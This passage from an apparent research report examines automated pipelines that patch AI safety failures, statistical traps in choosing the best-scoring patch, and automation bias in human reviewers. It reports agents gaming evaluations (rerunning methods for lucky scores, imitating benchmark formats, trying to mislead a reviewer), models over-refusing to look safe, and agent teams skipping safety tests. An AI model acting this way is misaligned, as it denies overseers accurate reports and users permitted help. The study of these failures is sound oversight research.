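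GPT-4o also measured harm in these experiments, so harm it failed to recognise could go uncounted. In a check on 400 examples, it caught all 200 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 200 harmless ones. But the harmful examples paired direct requests with simulated answers that fully complied, which are much easier to judge than the ambiguous responses on which the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* failed.

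Testing rules one at a time can miss side effects that add up across the full set. A set of about 240 rules blocked 4.4% of harmless requests. If each rule contributed equally and no two blocked the same request, one rule would block about one harmless request in 5,500. A test on 260 harmless requests would miss a rule like that 95% of the time, so a gate could approve all 240 even though together they block more than 4% of harmless requests. To prevent this, a developer has to test each new rule together with those already live and limit the total share of harmless requests they block.

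Nearly all of this damage came from text patterns. With text patterns alone, Slater blocked 279 of the 520 attacks and 5% of harmless requests. With similarity rules alone, it blocked 36 attacks and no harmless requests. One text pattern matches a word such as "hack" or "crack" shortly before "passwords" or "security", so it would also block a customer's question about how thieves crack passwords. A cautious gate could deploy similarity rules automatically and send text patterns to a reviewer, but this would automate only a small part of the protection.

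Slater suggests that attackers could make the damage worse by writing prompts that provoke overly broad rules, but did not test this. Anyone who publishes a badly labelled dataset might also affect what the system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) blocks. At intervals chosen by the user, such as every week, the system searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers and adds them to its knowledge bases without human intervention.

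### Fine-tuning from a single example

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fixes a failure by fine-tuning the model. It starts from one example of the bad behaviour, such as the model abandoning a correct answer because the user objected. The agent guesses why the prompt caused the failure, writes 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless counterparts based on that guess, measures how often the model fails, and then tries a slightly different guess. Ten rounds produce 50 to 60 kinds of query. The agent sets aside about a tenth of them, chosen to be unlike the rest, as an out-of-distribution test. It then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the settings and the mixture of data based on earlier results.

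A3's targets were a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on general benchmarks, and as few false alarms on harmless queries as possible. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the facts, the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3% of the out-of-distribution test and was overly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless queries. The 0.3-point miss is too small to matter, because the test had only about 110 harmful queries (a tenth of the query types, with 20 queries each), and 5.3% of that is roughly six failures.

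On an outside sycophancy benchmark, the failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. This result can't be compared directly with the 5.3% failure rate on A3's own test. The outside benchmark has different questions and scoring, and it includes situations, such as giving feedback on a user's work, that differ from the arguments over facts that made up most of A3's training data. The 5.3% is also only a final rate, so it doesn't show how much training reduced failures. On the outside benchmark, training removed 38% of the failures. If the original model had failed on 60% of A3's test, training would have removed 91% of the failures on that test.

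A3's own test is evidence that the patch stops failures similar to the original, while the outside benchmark is evidence about sycophancy in general. A confidence score based on A3's test would be far too high if a reviewer took it to apply to sycophancy in general.

A3's tests were also too imprecise to check its limit on lost capability. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, went from 52.9% to 52.4%, but each figure has a margin of error of 2.5 points, well over twice the drop that the limit allows.

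The recipe did not transfer well to Llama-3.1-8B. The agent had to use ordinary material for 85% of the training data to preserve the model's general abilities, and the sycophancy rate fell by little more than two points. Settings that had worked on Qwen, used with a random mixture of data, cut Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 46% to 12%. This is another reason to retest patches when the main model changes.

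### Automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the broadest test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time to fix. The ten failures included deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in data that a model reads). Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A monitor checked that the code didn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

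For each safety benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70 achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. The program combines the improvements on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so the result is zero if any of them fails to improve. It rejects a method if the 95% confidence interval on any of three capability benchmarks lies entirely below the original model's.

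The researchers hid a further safety benchmark from the agents by keeping it under a separate user account. The top-scoring method beat the original model on that benchmark for all ten failures. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case they also did better in Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the answers.

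These fixes made real improvements, but some are far from complete. The best method for sycophancy achieved 26% of the possible improvement. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the winning method lowered the prompt injection score from 8.7 to 2.1 but the deception score only from 7.5 to 5.7.

The results depended heavily on the variety of the tests. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two benchmarks it had not seen. They then scored three teams working on jailbreaks, each on a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero.

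This is a concern for the pharmacy's pipeline, which tests its rule on 200 rewordings of one attack, probably all of the same type. A few examples from each of several attack methods would be a better test of whether the patch stops variants.

The scores also became less informative toward the top, where a gate operates. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method scored 5.7 in the audit and a method near the middle scored 5.4, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the top-ranked method scored 2.1 and the median method 2.5. With so few methods this is only suggestive, but if it holds, raising the required score beyond the middle of the range would reject many patches without making the deployed ones much safer. At the bottom of the ranking, one method with a barely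 positive score made the model more deceptive than it was without training.

### Limits that let damage through

The capability check in these experiments could detect only large losses. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the winning method scored below the original model for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A single drop of that size might be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why the score fell in all ten cases.

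The check passed all of them because it used only 200 prompts. At an accuracy of 70%, the confidence interval is about 6 points either way, so two intervals overlap until the gap reaches nearly 13 points. With 50 prompts, a drop of 25 points could pass. A rule that rejects only proven damage is easier to satisfy with a smaller test, which gives developers an incentive to use fewer prompts.

The safer rule is to require evidence that the loss is small. To rule out a drop of more than 2 points with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 4,000 prompts for each model, even if the patch did no damage. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt can lower that number, because many answers will be equally good before and after the patch.

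Over-refusal needs its own limit because a model can easily look safe by refusing more. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiments, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for over-refusal achieved 80% of the possible improvement on HarmBench, compared with 29% for those they accepted. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Pipelines try to keep fixes from blocking harmless requests by training on harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. Ming and colleagues use this method for Sangfor's guard model. When the new threat is a topic, such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples are about that topic too, so the model can't label them correctly by blocking everything on the topic. One agent writes the examples and another checks their labels, but both work from the same description of the threat, so they may make the same mistake if it is wrong. The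 staff who confirmed the threat are the best protection against such mistakes. More generally, training data can pass a safety screen and still leave the model misaligned.

A search with a hard limit can also settle on patches that barely meet it. In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much. The winning version's estimated over-refusal was slightly worse than the limit, and it passed only because its confidence interval just reached the limit. The winner on a 72-billion-parameter model passed in the same way, by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. A patch that passes so narrowly has a good chance of failing a repeat test.

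In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) started with a copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B that had been abliterated, meaning modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They had GPT-6.1 Sol restore the model's safety, or "rebliterate" it. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote training conversations and fine-tuned the model many times. It could test each version as often as it liked on 338 development questions, but the final version was tested only once on another 337. GPT-6 Luna graded every answer three times.

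The acceptance rule combined five measures into a score. Regardless of its score, a version was ineligible if it gave more harmful help than the abliterated model or if its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by more than five percentage points. The table shows how the chosen version did on the final questions.

| Model | Combined score | Harmful help | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
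| Official Gemma | 79.5 | 26 of 663 judgments | 8 of 348 judgments |
| Abliterated Gemma | 45.5 | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| Chosen version | 93.3 | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 7.2%, which exceeds the five-point limit. A gate using only the combined score would have ranked this version above even Google's official release.

The size of the breach is uncertain because the 348 judgments cover only 116 questions, so the 25 refusals are equivalent to about eight refused questions. If the true refusal rate were 5%, eight or more questions would be refused about one time in five. The true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 13%. Since the test can't establish that the limit holds, the gate has enough reason to send the patch to a person.

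### Why the best of many patches looks too good

An agent that tries many patches and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck. Suppose every patch truly stops 90% of attack attempts and the pipeline tests each one on 100 attempts. A typical patch scores 90, but chance moves scores up or down by about three points. The table gives the exact results if the patches' errors are independent.

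| Patches tried | Average score of the best | Chance that the best scores at least 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 6% |
| 5 | 93 | 26% |
| 10 | 94 | 45% |
| 50 | 96 | 95% |
| 150 | 97 | over 99% |

With 50 patches, a gate that requires a score of 95 will almost certainly deploy at least one, although none of them is that good. Larger tests reduce the problem. With 1,000 attempts for each patch, the best of 50 would score about 92 on average. When some patches are better than others, choosing the top scorer does find a better patch, but its score still overstates its quality on average.

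In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some transcripts involved more than one kind of cheating). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result. The monitor and the agents were all Claude models, so the monitor may have missed some cheating.

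An honest search through many methods has the same statistical effect as those repeats. Chen and colleagues compared the best of roughly 150 methods from the agents with proposals from experienced human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents beat the human proposals on all seven failures for which people had submitted them, but Chen and colleagues point out that taking the best of so many noisy scores favours the agents.

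Testing the chosen patch on new cases removes this bias because its luck on the old cases doesn't carry over. If the pipeline picks the best of 50 patches and runs it on 100 attempts that weren't used to choose it, the patch's expected score is 90 again. The pipeline can then pass that score to the gate as an unbiased estimate.

The test is no longer fresh once someone uses it to choose among finalists. If the pipeline runs five finalists on the new attempts and keeps the best, the winner's average score goes back up to 93. Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake. After using the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they treated it as part of the selection and relied on Petri for the final test.

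Retries cause the same problem more slowly. A patch with a true rate of 90% has a 6% chance of reaching the 95% needed to pass, so a pipeline that keeps rewriting and retesting a rejected patch has a more than 50% chance of passing within 12 tries. Using new test cases for each try doesn't prevent this. Sangfor's rule that a person takes over after a second failure limits the chance to about 11%. A developer who allows more retries should record them all, then test the final version once more and accept that result.

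Reusing the same cases is also risky, because the agent can adapt a patch to them. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* describes how people reword prompts until the score on a supposedly held-out test improves. It recommends tuning on a separate validation set and reporting as much as possible about the tuning. The advice applies directly to system-prompt patches, because a pipeline can try hundreds of rewordings in an hour.

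An example from *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 90 of 100 trained AIs are misaligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Nine aligned and nine misaligned AIs pass, so choosing only among those raises the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 50%. Now suppose a small change can make any failing AI pass without making it more aligned. If developers train every AI until it passes, all 100 pass but only 10 are aligned, so passing the test is no longer evidence of alignment.

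Patch pipelines fall between these cases. An agent that receives only a total score can't adapt as precisely as direct training can, but over hundreds of attempts it can still learn what raises the score.

### Code that passes its tests

Software maintainers have long rejected some patches that pass every automated test. Such a patch may solve the problem in the wrong place, duplicate existing code or make later changes harder, none of which causes a test to fail. The pharmacy's rule against "script" has a similar fault.

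*Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) studies programs for statistical modelling that run normally but give wrong answers. Ordinary software tests could not detect these errors, but diagnostics that checked whether the programs' probabilities were statistically consistent could. Capable language models could use the diagnostic results to repair the code, whereas feedback from ordinary tests made the repairs worse. The repair experiments covered only eight bugs, though a larger study of real programs supports them. They suggest that a pipeline can do harm by repeatedly revising a patch against a test that doesn't measure the fault.

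Research on code also comes closest to measuring confidence in individual patches. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) seeks accurate estimates of the probability that an automatic revision is correct, including revisions that repair security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tests a form of routing in which a model rates its confidence that its own code is secure and repairs only code rated below 0.5. Vulnerable code that the model confidently considers secure is therefore never repaired. The study counts these cases as False Trust, defined as vulnerable code rated 0.8 or above.

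Code is easier to check than a safety patch. An expert can usually tell whether a short program has a security flaw by reading it, but whether a fine-tuned model has become less helpful depends on what millions of users will ask it.

### The missing measurement

None of the experiments on safety fixes gave each patch a probability of being good and then checked how often patches with that probability were good. We know of no published measurement of this kind elsewhere. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design, but labelling the patches would be expensive.

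The experimenters would collect every patch that several pipelines wrote, including the ones a gate would reject, and record a confidence score for each of the three claims before testing. People who could not see the scores would rerun each attack and judge whether the response was harmful. Red-teamers who had not seen the pipeline's tests would then spend a fixed time trying to bypass each patch, using several attack methods.

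The experimenters could look for other damage by replaying old traffic with and without the patch. This works well for filter rules because people need to read only the blocked messages. If the pharmacy's rule blocks two harmless messages in a thousand, replaying 100,000 messages would turn up about 200, and a reviewer would notice the problem with "script" within minutes. Fine-tuning may change every answer, so reviewers would have to compare a random sample of old and new answers without knowing which was which. Some damage would appear only later, so the experiment should also follow the deployed patches for several months.

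The main result would be the share of bad patches above each possible threshold, calculated separately for each kind of patch.

Starting with Chen and colleagues' methods would take fewer resources. Rerunning the training for a random 300 of them would take about 150 hours on a single GPU. Auditing each resulting model with Petri would then show how well the pipeline's scores predict an outcome that was not used to choose the methods. The audits would rely on a model's judgment, and the results would not apply to filter rules because the methods are all for fine-tuning. But the experiment would provide enough data to draw a curve, whereas Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure.

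A full experiment should also send the same patches to ordinary reviewers, show the score to only half of them, and count the bad patches each group catches.

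## Studies of people who review machine recommendations

Nobody appears to have published that comparison for safety patches, but similar experiments with pilots, doctors and programmers suggest how many bad patches a reviewer might miss.

The share of bad patches that reviewers catch can matter more than the quality of the gate. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 patches, the gate deploys 800 automatically, of which 1% are bad, and sends 200 to reviewers, of which 30% are bad. This means 8 bad patches go live without review and 60 go to reviewers. If reviewers catch 90% of those, they approve 6, and 14 bad patches go live in total. If they catch only 60%, they approve 24, and the total is 32. A gate that deployed no bad patches automatically would prevent 8 bad deployments, while raising the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 90% would prevent 18.

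### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it. The pharmacy's reviewer would make an omission error by overlooking the problem with "script" because no test had flagged it. The reviewer would make a commission error by approving the rule because of its high score, even though the same screen listed wrongly blocked customers.

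Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) adds that the participants were 80 student volunteers, so inexperience might explain the result. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found over-reliance among experts as well as beginners, especially when other tasks competed for their attention.

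In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, while seeing a suggested grade they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
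|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the drop from 60 points to 37. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The product was also made up, and radiologists might learn to distrust a real one that was wrong so often.

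A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without it. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readings, this is weak evidence that experience protects readers from being misled by false alarms.

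People can find wrong advice harder to reject when it comes with supporting evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But physicians who had been right kept their answer against the model's wrong one only 35% of the time when the wrong answer had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not fully explain these gaps.

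The citations made physicians worse at catching the model's mistakes, although the physicians still did better overall with the model. Catching the machine's mistakes is a patch reviewer's main job, and a report of passed tests next to a patch could similarly make reviewers worse at it.

Pathologists resisted wrong advice well in a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which they made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%), and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In Dratsch and colleagues' main test, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A gate's review queue may be more like that test, because it contains the patches on which the pipeline was least reliable.

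### Reviewing code and agents' work

Code review is probably the closest well-studied task to reviewing a patch. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs with planted faults. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it listed and looked mainly at the lines it flagged. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. In a third condition, developers received a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault. This also saved no time, because they still had to understand and check each comment.

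A test report could narrow a patch reviewer's attention in the same way. A reviewer who starts from the pharmacy's report may study the few attacks that got through and never check what words customers use for a prescription.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision, and those who saw more complex code accepted more incorrect revisions. If this carries over to patches, reviewers will find retrained classifiers, whose changes nobody can read line by line, harder to judge than filter rules.

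The same experiment found no clear effect from labelling a revision as human or AI work. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, found a similar result with 447 Microsoft engineers, who rated the same four pieces of code under different labels. Saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Changing the author's job title from the lowest engineering level to Principal raised ratings of identical code by about 0.15 standard deviations, and engineers also rated the code as more secure. The effect is small, and the number of comments didn't change. But if an author's job title can affect how engineers judge code, a confidence score beside a patch might too, since it at least appears relevant to the patch.

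These results conflict with what reviewers report about themselves. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The share who said they would block a change they were still uncertain about was 19.4% for human-written changes and 43.9% for AI-written ones. Reviewers may sincerely hold these standards without applying them, so a survey isn't a reliable way for a developer to estimate how many bad patches reviewers catch.

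Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes it had a fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily found the faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed the undetected ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault and misread it. When a bad patch gets a high confidence score, it usually has a fault that the checks didn't detect.

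Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

### Fatigue, hurry and rare failures

Reviewers also miss things for reasons unrelated to a machine's advice. Fatigue makes them worse as a session goes on, as in the simulations of reviewer drift described earlier, and time pressure makes them check less from the start. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked AI output less closely when they were rushing, when little was at stake, or when the system had done well so far. An experiment can isolate automation bias by giving people the same cases with and without the advice, under the same time limit.

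Another cause is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to need more evidence before reporting a target.

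Several of these causes could explain the results of an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

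The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habit, although testers who click through quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner. Even early on, 83% approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Each session had only one dangerous prompt, which is a very low prevalence. The testers also had less to lose because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Anthropic sells the classifier and was explaining why it had become the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

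People can miss many problems even when problems are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually let through about 40% of the overreaching actions. Another group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, mostly by approving them when asked. The two designs differed in several ways, so the drop in prompts may not have caused the extra approvals. But the result is evidence against the assumption that people who see fewer requests will examine each one more carefully.

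### How a gate changes what reviewers see

In the example of 1,000 patches, 68 (6.8%) are bad. The gate raises the share of bad patches to 30% in the review queue, which should help reviewers if the low-prevalence effect applies to patches. Suppose they would miss 16% of the bad patches if they reviewed everything, but only 10% in the smaller queue. Reviewing everything would then let 11 bad patches through, compared with 14 with the gate. The gate needs only one-fifth of the reviews, but the lower miss rate doesn't fully offset the eight bad patches that nobody checks.

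A higher prevalence of defects also makes a rejection more likely to be correct, just as it does for a judge's flags. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculates that 34.7% of AI code reviewers' rejections are of correct code if 10% of changes are defective, but only 12.1% if 30% are. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' error rates stay the same, but a person who finds a fault in every third patch may start to see faults in good ones.

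The gate could also lower reviewers' accuracy by removing the easy cases. If it deploys the obviously good patches and discards the obviously bad ones, reviewers see only the patches that the automatic tests left uncertain. A reviewer who caught 90% of bad patches in an ordinary mix might catch a much smaller share of the bad ones here.

By contrast, only 1% of the automatically deployed patches are bad, and someone auditing a random sample of them would face that same low prevalence. Searchers in Wolfe and colleagues' study missed 30% of targets at that prevalence. With the same miss rate, an audit of all 800 patches would find five or six of the eight bad ones.

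### Records of approvals and overrides

Clinicians' responses to medication alerts are a long record of how people handle a queue of warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are careless. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts. The researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

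Claude Code's users approve even more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that they approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic's figure was 97%. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But careful users would also reject more plans than commands, because a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command.

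An approval rate can't show how good the reviewing is, because it depends on how many requests deserve approval. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and so does one who refuses 3% at random. In the queue of 200 patches, one reviewer rejects 54 of the 60 bad patches and 7 of the 140 good ones, while another rejects 36 bad ones and 25 good ones. Both approve 139 patches, but the second approves four times as many bad ones. Anthropic's planted commands are better evidence of weak review than its 97% figure, because the right answer was known.

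Records from software projects have the same limitation. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while people write fewer review comments per line. The comment rate is far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Reviewers might be overwhelmed, or the code might contain less worth commenting on. Comparing the number of faults later found in code with and without comments would help separate these explanations.

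### Remedies

Hiding the confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict should keep the reviewer's judgment independent. Tufano and colleagues' results support this indirectly, since developers who started without a machine's review searched more varied parts of the code. But no experiment has shown that having the reviewer judge first solves the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. It also describes an experiment in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't correct this, so showing the reasons for a score can't replace hiding it.

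A score can still influence reviewers who see it after making their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A developer could let reviewers who have seen the score change a verdict only from approval to rejection. The developer could also record both verdicts to measure how often the score changes a decision and whether the change is for the better.

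Planting known bad patches is the best-supported way to measure review, since Anthropic did essentially this in its experiment. As in that experiment, approving a planted patch must not deploy it. The measurement is imprecise when few patches are planted. In the earlier example, where reviewers caught 30 of 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%. In the queue example, that would mean 16 to 33 bad patches going live, which covers most of the range between good and poor reviewers. The planted patches must also resemble real failures, or reviewers will look better than they are.

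Planting known bad patches might also improve review by making bad patches less rare. Adding 11 to an audit sample of 100 that contains one bad patch would raise the share of bad patches from 1% to about 11%. A similar change roughly halved the miss rate in Wolfe and colleagues' searches, but this is untested for patches. It would not help reviewers who learned to recognise the planted patches.

The evidence for requiring a written reason is weaker. Such a rule is meant to make reviewers feel accountable, and Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability with professional pilots in a simulator. Imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people already. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, in which developers explain their work to an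 independent auditor without AI assistance and stop that work if they can't. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tested whether this catches more faults.

As with judges, a second reviewer helps only if the two miss different bad patches. If each catches 60% of the 60 bad patches and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%, and the total number of bad patches that go live falls from 32 to about 18, but it stays at 32 if they always miss the same ones. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later flight experiment that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation hadn't reported and to follow its wrong directions. The second person should therefore review the patch without seeing the first verdict.

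The largest field trial, reported by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, covered more than 15,000 code changes at Meta that a model had rated among the riskiest 5%. In a random half of the trial, software assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience and asked code authors for a written reason if they tried to proceed without resolving the warning. As a result, the share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%.

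The trial can't show which of the two measures helped. It also used the model's own risk score as the outcome rather than the number of faults that reached users, and authors might learn to lower the score without making the code safer. The equivalent for a patch gate would be revising a patch until its confidence rises, which has the same weakness as repeated testing.

In Skitka and colleagues' crew experiment, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the systems too much. The experiment suggests that this awareness alone may do little to help reviewers notice damage that no test has reported.

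Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An ordinary customer chatbot usually isn't high-risk, and a developer's internal gate for patches probably isn't either. Under the Act's original schedule, most of these duties would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

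### When the reviewers are AI agents

A developer with too few reviewers might give the job to AI agents, but agents can also check less when they share responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight coders. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software could not both catch nearly every case and meet the cost target, so the agents had to choose.

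With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The same model's gap was only 3 points on a second task, building a news recommender, so a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from one test. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and less likely to fix the harm they found. Across the models on the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

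Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The study covered only Claude models, and the agents were building software, not approving patches. But a patching pipeline often divides the work similarly, with separate agents to find the attack, write the rule and run the tests. Each could do its task correctly without any of them checking whether customers can still ask about a "script".

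## Trials and field data from complete routing systems

Hospitals and software companies already use scores to decide how much human attention a case gets, and some have counted the failures that followed. These counts reflect effects that don't show up when gates and reviewers are tested separately, such as how well reviewers handle the cases a gate sends them.

### One reader or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The randomised MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could identify the scans that need only one radiologist. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

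*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes a system in which the AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so every scan still had a human reader.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported group needed 44% less reading, so nearly nine in ten scans had a single reader. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.0 in the other. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

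Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, because with so few interval cancers, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%.

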